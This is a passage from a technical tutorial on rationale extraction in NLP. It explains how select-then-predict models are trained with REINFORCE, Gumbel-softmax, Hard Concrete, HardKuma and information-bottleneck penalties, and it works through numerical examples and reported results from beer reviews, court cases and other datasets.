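When the selector draws each word independently, it cannot take into account what it has already picked. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a version that goes through the text in order and uses its earlier choices to compute the next probability. This version can continue a phrase it has started, or skip a word it has already selected elsewhere.

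### What a selected word costs

For a given text and mask, the cost is

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ1 × number of kept tokens + λ2 × number of switches

where a switch is a change between 0 and 1 from one token to the next, and λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the two penalties. The mask is random, so training minimises the expected cost:

expected cost = sum over all masks z of p(z) × cost(z)

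where p(z) is the probability that the selector draws mask z. The full objective adds this up over all training texts.

Both masks for "a pleasant amber colour" keep two tokens, but 0110 has two switches and 1010 has three, so their penalties are 2λ1 + 2λ2 and 2λ1 + 3λ2. In their main beer experiments, Lei and colleagues tried λ1 values from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ2 to twice λ1. With λ1 = 0.0003, the penalties are 0.0018 for 0110 and 0.0024 for 1010.

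These amounts are small, but so are the prediction errors. Ratings go from 0 to 5 stars before scaling, so an error of half a star is 0.1 on the scaled range and adds 0.01 to the training objective. Keeping all 145 words of an average review would add 0.0435, slightly more than a full-star error.

The ratio between λ1 and λ2 also affects which words are highlighted. When λ2 is twice λ1, selecting an isolated word in the middle of a text adds λ1 + 2λ2, or 5λ1, to the penalty, while extending an existing phrase by one word adds only λ1. Filling a gap of one to three words between selected words lowers the penalty, because removing two switches subtracts 4λ1 and each added word adds only λ1. Filling a four-word gap leaves the penalty unchanged. A highlight can therefore contain words such as "of" and "the" that contribute nothing to the prediction.

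If λ2 is too large, the model can avoid the continuity penalty by selecting the whole text or none of it, because neither mask switches between keeping and dropping words.

The weights set the penalty for each selected word but do not fix how many words the model selects. Lei and colleagues had to try several values to get highlights of a reasonable length. Later methods let the user set a target selection rate directly.

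### Why ordinary backpropagation fails

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to compute how a small change in each parameter would affect it. This works for the predictor, because once the selector has sampled a mask, the predictor is an ordinary network with a shorter input.

Backpropagation does not work for the selector. One way to draw a mask value is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the token if the number is below the token's probability. Suppose the random number is 0.4 and the probability is 0.80. The selector keeps the token, and would also keep it at 0.79 or 0.81. A small change in the probability changes neither the mask nor the loss, so the slope is zero. The only exception is a probability of exactly 0.4, where the mask value jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along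 the path from loss to parameter, so one zero makes the whole product zero. The selector would learn nothing, not even to select fewer words, because the two penalties also depend on the sampled mask.

The expected cost does change smoothly with the probabilities. Calculating it exactly would require running the predictor on every possible mask. A four-word text has only 16 masks, but a 145-word text has more than 10^43, which is too many to run.

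### The score-function gradient

Lei and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the expected cost from a few sampled masks. Their method is a form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, also known as the score-function estimator. Let θ be a parameter of the selector. Once the mask is fixed, the cost no longer depends on θ, so only the probabilities change:

slope = sum over z of cost(z) × ∂p(z)/∂θ

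This is still a sum over all masks. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∂log p(z)/∂θ = (∂p(z)/∂θ) / p(z), so one can replace ∂p(z)/∂θ with p(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ:

slope = sum over z of p(z) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ

Because each term is weighted by p(z), the sum is an average over masks that the selector draws. It can be estimated by averaging cost(z) × ∂log p(z)/∂θ over a few drawn masks. The method differentiates only the logarithm of the mask's probability, which is a smooth function of the selector's parameters, so it never has to differentiate through the mask itself.

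The estimate is right on average, but individual samples can be far off. For example, suppose a text has a single token, which the selector keeps with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 if it keeps the token and 0.6 if it drops it. The expected cost falls by 0.4 for each unit of probability, so the true slope is −0.4 and training should raise the probability. The derivative of the log-probability is 1/0.5 = 2 when the token is kept and −2 when it is dropped. A sample that keeps the token gives an estimate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and a sample that drops it gives 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. These average to −0.4, but half of all samples give an estimate with the wrong sign, which pushes the selector towards dropping a useful word.

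Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the cost can reduce this noise. With a baseline of 0.4, the two estimates are (0.2 − 0.4) × 2 = −0.4 and (0.6 − 0.4) × (−2) = −0.4, so every sample gives the correct slope. *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators* (2022) explains that a constant baseline never biases the estimate, because the average of ∂log p(z)/∂θ over all masks is zero. This average is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. A good baseline for each mask is the average cost of the other masks drawn for the same text.

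In longer texts, no constant baseline removes all the noise. The predictor's error is a single number that depends on all the selected words, and the method uses it to adjust the probability of every word. If a mask contains both "pleasant" and "the" and the prediction is good, the method raises the probability of each. Suppose that each of 145 words has a probability of 0.5 and that each independently raises or lowers the cost by the same amount. Even with the best constant baseline, the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is then 12 times the slope it estimates. It would take 144 samples per text to reduce the noise to the size of the slope.

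Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, describes the same difficulty, that the number of possible selections grows exponentially and no intermediate reward shows which choices were good. The method also treats the predictor as a black box, so it doesn't use the gradient that would show how each kept word affected the error. *REBAR* (2017) suggests that the variance tends to be too high for the estimator to be useful without a carefully chosen baseline. That is too pessimistic for beer reviews, where Lei and colleagues got good results and mentioned variance reduction only as a possible improvement. They trained on tens of thousands of reviews, so much of the noise could average out over many small updates.

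### Precision on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three aspects of the beer reviews: appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They checked the highlights against 994 reviews with sentence labels.

To find training reviews with less correlated ratings, "Rationalizing Neural Predictions" fitted a linear regression that predicted each aspect's rating from the other four, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. The resulting training sets are somewhat unusual, since they favour beers that, for example, look much better or worse than their other ratings suggest. The paper left out taste because it was still more than 50% correlated with the overall rating.

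They compared their model with two baselines. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, which used single words and pairs of adjacent words and highlighted those with the largest weights. The other was a neural network with attention, which highlighted the words with the highest attention weights. All the methods selected nearly the same share of the text. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect.

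| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector with independent draws | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector with dependent draws | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Share of words selected | 13–14 | 7 | 7 |

All values are percentages. In a review of average length, 7% is about ten words and 13% about nineteen.

The SVM probably does badly because a word such as "great" has the same weight whatever it describes. The attention model does much better, but it can use the whole text for its prediction, so training does little to concentrate its weights on the relevant sentence. The select-then-predict model gains 7 points over attention for smell and about 15 points for the other two aspects. The version with dependent draws generally learned faster than the one with independent draws, but both selected poorly in the first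 few passes through the data and finished with similar results.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replicated the result in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. Their rebuilt model had precisions of 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate at the same selection rates.

These figures are impressive for a model trained without highlights, but they measure performance on a fairly easy task. The precision shows that the selector found text on the right topic. It doesn't show whether the selector found the words that express an opinion, or how much relevant text it missed.

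In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues tested whether highlights were useful for finding similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. They trained a model to rank questions by their similarity to a given question and scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100% if all the truly similar questions come first. The model scored 53.0% using the full body of each question. With words chosen by the dependent selector, it scored 54.6% using about 12% of the words and 55.6% using about 33%, so leaving out irrelevant detail helped slightly. It scored 60.0% using only the titles, which are summaries written by the people asking and also make up about 10% of the text. The selector did find useful fragments, including error messages that the titles often omit.

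### Unstable training

The noisy gradient caused more problems in later experiments. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained Lei and colleagues' model five times on film-review sentences, changing only the random seed. When the model had to select one continuous span, its F1 score for the sentiment labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Jain and colleagues' own method, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 when it used attention scores to choose the span. On news articles, the older model's scores ranged only from 0.85 to 0.89, so the instability depends heavily on the data.

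Jain and colleagues also had to search extensively for good values of λ1 and λ2, and repeat the search for each highlight length. The model tended to select the whole text or nothing, the two cases in which the continuity penalty is zero. For a fair comparison, they forced it to select a fixed number of words at test time. Their version used BERT instead of recurrent networks and a modified length penalty, which may have caused some of these problems. Still, anyone who trains such a model should run it with several seeds before trusting one set of highlights.

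### The same penalties on court cases

The penalties reflect assumptions about what makes a good highlight, which may not suit other kinds of text. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, tested these penalties on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs, about 25 per case in the test set. The model uses these facts to predict which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused a state of violating, and it selects whole paragraphs as its rationale. A paragraph about a beating by police officers suggests a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture, while one about where the applicant lives supports no claim.

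The selector in this model keeps a paragraph if its score is above 0.5. Chalkidis and colleagues passed the gradient back as if this threshold were not there, instead of using REINFORCE. They had two sets of reference highlights. For all cases, they extracted the paragraphs that the court cited in its decision. For 50 test cases, a legal expert marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations.

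The length penalty was the gap between the selected share of paragraphs and a target of 30%, so it penalized selecting too few paragraphs as much as selecting too many. Without the penalty, the model selected 90% of the paragraphs on average. With a small weight on the penalty, the share fell to about 30% and classification performance barely dropped.

The continuity penalty reduced agreement with the court's citations. Chalkidis and colleagues measured agreement by taking the model's most confident selections, as many as there were cited paragraphs, and computing the percentage that the court had cited. On the development cases, this was 39.0% without the penalty, 34.1% with a weight of 0.01 and 23.9% with a weight of 0.1. The first drop is within the variation between runs, but the second is far larger. At the higher weight, the model also missed its length target. It selected 49% of the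 paragraphs on average, with large differences between runs, perhaps because some runs avoided the penalty by selecting nearly everything. Chalkidis and colleagues had predicted that continuity would not help, because each paragraph makes sense on its own and the important facts need not be next to one another.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tested a comprehensiveness penalty, which Yu and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for selecting words. The model predicts again using only the paragraphs it did not select, and is penalised unless this prediction is worse than the first by a set margin. The aim is to leave no useful evidence outside the selected paragraphs. A fixed margin is hard to choose when a case can have several labels of very different difficulty, so Chalkidis and colleagues also tried a version that instead penalises similarity between the network's internal representations of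 the selected and unselected text.

A mask that finds only two of three important paragraphs may still outperform the text it leaves out. A "singularity" penalty therefore also requires the selection to outperform a random selection of the target size. The penalty is given less weight when the two selections overlap.

| Penalties | Agreement with the expert (50 cases) | Agreement with the court's citations (1,000 cases) | Measured comprehensiveness |
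|---|---|---|---|
| None (random paragraphs) | 35.1 ± 1.7 | 30.7 ± 0.7 | – |
| Length | 51.9 ± 5.7 | 39.0 ± 3.9 | 0.181 |
| Length and comprehensiveness, original version | 48.9 ± 6.5 | 39.1 ± 5.6 | 0.171 |
| Length and comprehensiveness, similarity version | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 42.7 ± 1.8 | 0.156 |
| Length and singularity | 53.6 ± 2.3 | 43.3 ± 2.3 | 0.204 |

Agreement is in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Comprehensiveness here refers to the probability of the correct labels, and higher is better.

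Most of the improvement over random selection comes from training with the length penalty alone. Singularity has the best average in every column, but its lead on the expert's cases is smaller than the spread between runs. Its more convincing benefit is that its runs differ less from one another. Both versions of the comprehensiveness penalty slightly lowered the property they were meant to increase.

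These highlights also may not be faithful, because the network mixes information between paragraphs before the selector chooses among them, so a selected paragraph can carry information from an unselected one. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge this leak. The model of Lei and colleagues avoids it by giving the predictor only the original selected words.

When the model's highlights differed from the expert's, the model had often picked paragraphs that merely tend to accompany an allegation. For example, it selected mentions of medical examinations as support for Article 3 even when there was no concrete evidence of ill-treatment. The penalties probably cannot prevent this, because a selector trained on the labels learns to keep whatever helps predict them, and medical examinations may well help predict which article an applicant will invoke.

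## How can the number of selected words be set during training?

Lei and colleagues add a penalty of λ1 for each selected word, so the number of words the model keeps depends on how much each one helps. Suppose the five most useful words in a review lower the squared error by 0.0100, 0.0040, 0.0010, 0.0005 and 0.0001, regardless of which other words are selected. The model keeps four of them if λ1 is 0.0003 and two if it is 0.0020. Measuring ratings in stars instead of on the scale from 0 to 1 makes every squared error 25 times larger, and the model then keeps all five words at either value of λ1.

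Nobody knows these reductions in advance, so researchers must find the weight by trial. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) searched weights from 0.0001 to 1 for penalties of this kind because the results were sensitive to the choice.

### Penalising the average gate

Plain penalties are still in use. Xia, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis*, describe DABS, a model that judges the sentiment towards each thing a sentence mentions. If the food was excellent and the service terrible, it should label "food" positive and "service" negative. For each such aspect, the model gives every token t a gate w(t), a number between 0 and 1. Several tokens can have high gates at once, whereas ordinary attention weights have to share a total of 1.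 The gates then weight the tokens' vectors C(t):

evidence = sum of w(t) × C(t) / (sum of w(t) + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The training loss includes λ times the average gate. This pushes the gates down, but there is no target for how far.

A low average gate is weak evidence here that the model selected few words, because the formula divides by the sum of the gates. Gates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 give the three tokens 62%, 31% and 8% of the weight. Gates of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 give nearly the same weights if ε is small enough, yet the penalty is 90% lower. The model also feeds its classifier a second summary that averages over all tokens and ignores the gates, so the words with high gates are not necessarily the only ones it used. This is not a defect for the main purpose of Xia and colleagues, which was to save computation on sentences with several aspects.

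*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also uses fixed weights without a target rate. Its model produces one mask per class, and for the correct class the penalty is

0.2 × (average mask value)² + 0.001 × average mask value

Because the selection rate is squared, removing another word lowers the penalty less as the selection shrinks, about a fifth as much at a rate of 10% as at 50%. The squared term has a weight of only 0.05 for the other classes, because training does not reward the model for keeping words for a wrong label.

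### Penalising the distance from a target rate

A common remedy is to state the desired rate and penalise the gap:

penalty = λ × |average mask value − target rate|

Chalkidis and colleagues used this penalty with a target of 30% on their court cases. The penalty still has a weight, λ, but its exact value matters less. In a text of 100 tokens with λ = 1, each token above or below the target adds 0.01 to the loss. If selecting one token beyond the target would lower the prediction loss by less than 0.01, the best selection rate is exactly the target, and doubling λ doesn't change it. With a plain penalty, doubling λ usually reduces the number of selected words.

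The symmetric gap has the drawback that a text with only one relevant phrase must still fill its quota. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, charge only for excess:

penalty = λ × max(number of selected words − s, 0)

where s is the budget. They treat switches between selected and unselected words in the same way, so a text can have a few separate phrases before the continuity penalty applies. With a budget of 20 words, selecting 5 costs nothing and selecting 30 costs 10λ.

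The penalty also depends on whether one computes the gap between the selected share of words and the target for each text or for a whole batch. If the target is 20% and a model selects 5% of the words in one text and 35% in another, the average is exactly on target. A penalty on the batch average is therefore zero, while a penalty on each text is positive for both because each is 15 points off.

A stated target may need adjusting to produce the desired selection rate. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) varied the target setting between 0.1 and 0.3 to get selection rates of around 10%, 20% or 30%.

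Researchers also have to choose the target selection rate. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) sets it close to the share of text that people highlighted, and Paranjape and colleagues recommend the same when annotations exist. This is reasonable for comparing highlights of equal length, but it means that even a model trained without human highlights depends on them for its selection rate. For beer reviews, only the test set has such annotations, so Paranjape and colleagues tuned their settings on it, which probably makes their beer results look somewhat better than they should.

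### Gumbel-softmax

Even with a target rate, ordinary backpropagation cannot pass gradients through a random mask of zeros and ones. The score-function gradient avoids this problem, but Paranjape and colleagues found it quite unstable. The alternative is to draw mask values that change smoothly with the selector's probabilities.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an old method for drawing one of several options at random. One takes the logarithm of each option's probability, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution (the noise is −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1) and picks the option with the largest total. Each option then wins with exactly its own probability. Picking the largest total is a sudden jump, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, which gives every option a share:

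share of option i = exp((log π(i) + g(i)) / τ) / sum over j of exp((log π(j) + g(j)) / τ)

Here π(i) is the probability of option i, g(i) is its noise and τ is a setting known as the temperature. For a token there are only two options, keep and drop. If the keep probability is p, the share of "keep" simplifies to

s = sigmoid( [log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ )

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

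For a token with p = 0.80, a draw of u = 0.4 and a temperature of 0.5, log(p/(1 − p)) is 1.386 and log(u/(1 − u)) is −0.405. Their sum divided by the temperature is 1.96, and the sigmoid of 1.96 gives a mask value of 0.877. If p rises to 0.81 and u stays the same, the mask value rises to 0.890. Because this change is not zero, backpropagation can carry the gradient of the predictor's loss back to p. Unlike the score-function method, it can also show for each word separately whether a higher mask value would have lowered the loss.

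At a temperature of 0.1, the same token gets a mask value above 0.9999, but the slope almost vanishes. Most draws at a low temperature give such tiny slopes and a few give very large ones, so the gradient becomes noisy again. At a high temperature, the gradient is steadier but many mask values are far from 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, stopping before zero. Paranjape and colleagues fixed it at 0.7.

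On images of handwritten digits, the smooth draws of Gumbel-softmax gave lower losses than the score-function gradient. Jang and colleagues trained networks with on/off variables to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and the test loss was 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 72.0 with the score-function gradient. When the networks generated whole digits, the losses were 105.0 and 112.2, respectively.

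A "straight-through" version rounds the value to 0 or 1 for the prediction but uses the smooth slope for learning. Its masks contain only 0s and 1s at any temperature, but the slope comes from a different calculation than the one the network performed. With on/off variables, its loss was 59.3 in the first task and 111.5 in the second, where it hardly improved on the score-function gradient.

### Hard Concrete: masks with exact zeros

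Without rounding, a Gumbel-softmax mask never removes a word. A mask value of 0.01 shrinks the word's embedding to a hundredth of its size but keeps the proportions between its numbers, so a predictor could learn to scale them up again. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that only a true zero is guaranteed to hide a token completely.

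Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, found a way to get exact zeros and still have useful slopes. They wanted to remove unneeded parts of a network, but the same method works for words. It has three steps:

1. Draw a value s between 0 and 1 with the two-option formula above.
2. Stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
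3. Set negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, and a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Any draw below 0.1/1.2, or about 0.083, removes the word entirely. The resulting distribution is called Hard Concrete because "concrete" is another name for the Gumbel-softmax distribution.

The chance that the mask value is not zero has a simple formula:

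P(not zero) = sigmoid( log(p / (1 − p)) − τ × log(0.1 / 1.1) )

For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 this gives 0.77, so p is no longer the probability of keeping the word. At these settings, a word's mask value is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest.

When a draw is exactly 0 or 1, the slope is zero, so the prediction error provides no signal for adjusting that word's selection. Louizos and colleagues did not expect this to matter much, since other draws for the same word fall between 0 and 1.

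De Cao and colleagues compared Hard Concrete masks with the score-function gradient on short film-review sentences. They used exhaustive search to find the smallest sets of words that preserved a classifier's prediction, then tried to find these sets by learning a mask for each sentence. The Hard Concrete masks were optimal for 33% of sentences, against 9% with the score-function gradient, even though the latter used a baseline to reduce its noise. The F1 scores for individual words were 81% and 74%, respectively.

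### HardKuma

Bastings and colleagues brought this stretching and clipping to select-then-predict models. They replaced the Gumbel-softmax draw with one from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two shape settings, a and b. The selector computes both for every token. Bastings and colleagues chose this distribution because it closely resembles the better-known Beta distribution, whose behaviour they found easier to reason about, and because the chance that a draw k is at most x is easy to calculate:

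F(x) = 1 − (1 − x^a)^b

To draw a value, one takes a uniform random number u and computes k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a). Because k is smooth in a and b, backpropagation works. The stretched value is t = 1.2k − 0.1, and clipping t to the range from 0 to 1 gives the mask value, which follows the HardKuma distribution.

One can now calculate the chance of an exact zero. The stretched value is zero or less whenever k is at most 0.1/1.2, or 0.0833. With a = 0.5 and b = 2,

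P(mask value = 0) = F(0.0833) = 1 − (1 − √0.0833)² = 1 − 0.711² ≈ 0.49

The chance of exactly 1 is (1 − √0.9167)², or about 0.2%. In the remaining 50% of draws, the mask value is a fraction. A draw of u = 0.3 gives k = 0.027 and a mask value of 0, while u = 0.8 gives k = 0.306 and a mask value of 0.27. The selector can make a word more likely to be kept by changing a and b. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, the chance of zero falls to 0.3% and the chance of exactly 1 rises to 40%.

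After training, the model no longer draws mask values at random. It gives each token a value of 0, 1 or a fraction, whichever is most likely, and the fraction it uses is the average of the unstretched distribution. For a = 0.5 and b = 2, a fraction is slightly more likely than 0, and the average is 1/6. The predictor would receive this word at a sixth of its normal strength, but the highlight would include it in full, because Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero mask value as selected. This is the cautious choice, since even a word with a small mask value can influence the prediction.

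On beer reviews, 98.1% of the words HardKuma selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. These are 3.3, 1.7 and 9.3 points higher, respectively, than for Bastings and colleagues' reimplementation of the older model. However, the two models also differed in how the selection rate was set during training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the new distribution.

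### The expected number of selected words

A mask drawn at random has a random length, but its expected length is easy to compute. It is the sum of the chances that each token's mask value is not zero:

expected number selected = sum over i of [1 − P(mask value i = 0)]

Researchers call the number of nonzero values the L0 norm, so a penalty on its expected value is an expected L0 penalty. If the four tokens of "a pleasant amber colour" have chances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of a nonzero value, the expected number is the sum of these chances, 2.2, which is a selection rate of 55%.

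The expected number of switches follows from the same chances. "A" and "pleasant" differ if the mask drops "A" and keeps "pleasant" (0.8 × 0.9) or the other way round (0.2 × 0.1), which adds up to 0.74. The other two pairs contribute 0.26 and 0.62, so the total is 1.62. This calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If each choice depends on earlier ones, as in the beer experiments, the model computes each chance given the choices drawn so far.

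These sums are smooth functions of the selector's settings, so training can lower them without first drawing a mask and counting the words it keeps. The same is true without HardKuma, since the expected length of a mask of plain zeros and ones is the sum of the keep probabilities. The stretched distributions are necessary for the other half of the loss, which requires an actual mask for the predictor.

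### A weight that adjusts itself

Bastings and colleagues use the expected selection rate to remove the search for a penalty weight. They treat the weight as a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising one quantity while holding another at a fixed value. The objective is

max over λ, min over the model of: prediction loss + λ × (expected rate − target rate)

Training updates the model to lower this quantity, as usual, but updates λ to raise it. When the model selects more than the target, the bracket is positive and λ increases, which strengthens the penalty on selecting words. When it selects less, λ decreases. λ stops changing only when the expected rate equals the target.

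Suppose the prediction loss is (1 − R)²/2, where R is the selection rate. For a given weight λ, the best rate is R = 1 − λ. The target is 20%, and each update adds half of the excess to λ. Starting from zero, λ takes the values 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the selection rate falls from 100% to 60%, 40%, 30% and 25%. λ approaches 0.8 and the rate approaches 20%. If the prediction loss were twice as large, the required weight would be 1.6, and the same procedure would find it without anyone having to know it in advance.

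In practice, the model and the weight change at the same time, so the model never fully adapts to one weight before the next update. Still, on beer reviews HardKuma selected the percentages of words that Bastings and colleagues had targeted, 13% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. They set only the selection rate this way and chose the weight for continuity by trial. They also used HardKuma for attention between two sentences, with a target of 10% nonzero attention weights, and got 8.5%.

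Training became unstable when the self-adjusting weight was used on the older model with its score-function gradient, and it sometimes ended with every word selected. That model's weights were therefore tuned by hand. The instability suggests that the method needs a fairly steady gradient.

De Cao and colleagues explain an existing classifier by minimising the expected number of kept words, subject to a limit on how much the output may change. For sentiment, they set this limit at a divergence of 0.5, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the classifier was originally certain of a label, this allows the label's probability to fall to about 0.61. Their λ rises when the output has changed too much, which makes the mask keep more words. The user sets how closely the shortened text must reproduce the prediction, and this determines its length. This suits someone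 who wants to know how many words a classifier needs, but a layout with room for ten highlighted words requires a limit on length.

### The information bottleneck

Paranjape and colleagues derive their penalty from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all reviews are positive, a reader who has seen none of a review's text has an uncertainty of log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a rationale always determines the label, its mutual information with the label is 0.69. If it leaves the reader 90% sure, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 nats and the mutual information is about 0.37. An irrelevant rationale has a mutual information of zero.

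The information bottleneck principle is to find a compressed version of the input that reveals as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. With text X, rationale Z and label Y, one minimises

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

where I stands for mutual information and β sets the balance. A network cannot compute either term exactly, so Paranjape and colleagues use bounds. The predictor's log-probability of the correct label replaces the information about the label. For the information about the text, one would need to know how often each rationale occurs across all texts, and they substitute a fixed guess, that the mask keeps each unit with probability π. This probability is the prior. The training loss becomes

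−log(probability of the correct label) + β × sum over i of KL(p(i), π)

where β now multiplies the compression term. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selection probability p of one unit is from the prior:

KL(p, π) = p × log(p / π) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − π))

With a prior of 0.2, the costs are as follows.

| Selection probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
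| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.61 |

A count-based penalty applies only to kept words, but this one also adds 0.22 nats for each word the model is certain to drop. For a ten-word text in which the model is certain to keep two words and drop eight, the penalty is 5.0 nats. If each word instead has a 0.2 probability of being kept, the expected number of kept words is still two, but the penalty is zero, even though the words are selected at random, regardless of the text. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using the text to choose which words to keep.

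Taken literally, the formula penalizes this heavily. Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1, and on a balanced two-label task, knowing the label instead of guessing reduces the loss by only 0.69 nats. Raising a single probability from 0.2 to 0.9 adds more than that to the penalty. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds very little, though, so the model can still rank the words by usefulness without choosing any of them firmly. The ranking is enough at test time, when Paranjape and colleagues keep the units with the highest probabilities until they reach the prior rate.

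The main experiments select whole sentences instead of words. They compare the method with a penalty that applies only when the selection exceeds the target, and measure the average share of sentences included in randomly drawn masks.

| Dataset | Target rate | Penalty on excess | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| MultiRC | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
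| BoolQ | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The bottleneck stays within two points of the target on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternative, which doesn't discourage short selections. With random masks, a penalty that applies only to selections above the target even pushes the average below it. If a text has ten sentences, each selected with a probability of 0.2, the masks have two sentences on average, but some have three or four, and the shorter masks don't offset the penalty on these. Paranjape and colleagues did not test a penalty on deviations in both directions, which might have come closer to the target.

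In a version that selects words, run on two of the datasets, the bottleneck overlapped more with human highlights than the penalty on excess did, scoring 52.1 versus 48.9 on film reviews and 27.0 versus 25.7 on MultiRC. The choice of distribution seems to matter less. Combining the bottleneck with Kumaraswamy draws to select sentences changed overlap on the development data from 21.8 to 21.5 on film reviews and left it at 45.5 on FEVER.

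Letting the model learn the prior still leaves a setting to choose. When Paranjape and colleagues tried this, both methods selected at least 96% of the sentences, because the model could avoid the penalty by raising the prior along with its own probabilities. Adding a second penalty, on high priors, reduced the share selected by the bottleneck method to 45% on film reviews and 14% on FEVER, but the weight of that penalty also has to be chosen.

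### An average, an expectation or an exact count

A user who asks for 20% of the words may want 20% on average over a dataset, an expected 20% for each text, or exactly 20 words from every 100-word text.

| Method | What the user sets | What training or selection controls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty on the average mask | A weight | No particular rate |
| Penalty on the gap for a batch | A rate | The average over texts |
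| Self-adjusting weight with HardKuma | A rate | The average expected rate over texts |
| Penalty on the gap for each text | A rate | The rate for each text, approximately |
| Information bottleneck | A prior rate | The expected rate for each text, approximately |
| Keeping the top-ranked words | A number or share | The exact count |

The self-adjusting weight controls the average number of selected words because all texts share one λ. More words than average can be selected from a long, ambivalent review if fewer are selected from a blunt one. This is sensible when texts differ in how much evidence they contain, but it doesn't guarantee that any single highlight is short.

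The information bottleneck pulls the selection rate of every text towards the prior. With a prior of 0.2, a text of ten words with an expected selection rate of 40% incurs a penalty of at least 1.05 nats, even if the model selects almost nothing in another text. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that their method adapts better to individual texts, noting that the number of selected sentences varied more than with the penalty on excess. Some of that variation is expected, though, because their method also selected more sentences.

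Setting the expected number of selected words still lets the actual number vary from one mask to another. If each of the 145 words in an average beer review has an independent 10% chance of selection, the expected number is 14.5, but the standard deviation is 3.6, and anything from 7 to 22 words would be unsurprising. Removing the randomness after training can shift the number further. In a text where every token has a = 0.5 and b = 2, HardKuma's expected selection rate is 51%, but taking the most likely outcome for each token keeps all of them, because a fraction is slightly more likely than a zero for each one. Real selectors give different tokens very different settings, so the error should be much smaller, but one should measure the selection rate on the masks that users will see.

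Keeping only the top-ranked words at test time fixes the number selected. Paranjape and colleagues chose this partly because random masks differ from run to run, which makes methods hard to compare. But a text with one decisive phrase then gets as many highlighted words as any other text of the same length. Unless training enforces an exact budget, the predictor also learns from masks of varying length and may be less reliable at the fixed one.

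## Can words be selected without random sampling?

Most of the selectors described so far draw a random mask for each text during training. The predictor may therefore receive "pleasant amber" on one pass through a review and "a colour" on the next. It has to learn from these changing words, while the selector learns from the predictor's outputs for them.

In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained several models with five random seeds each. On hotel reviews labelled by what guests thought of the location, the score-function model, which had to select one continuous span, had an F1 for predicting the labels that ranged from 0.34 to 0.72. With Gumbel-softmax, the range was 0.65 to 0.84. HardKuma, which also samples, ranged only from 0.88 to 0.92, but it needed careful tuning. Sampling can work, but it makes training fragile. The alternative is to compute the selection directly from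 the words' scores.

### Sparsemax

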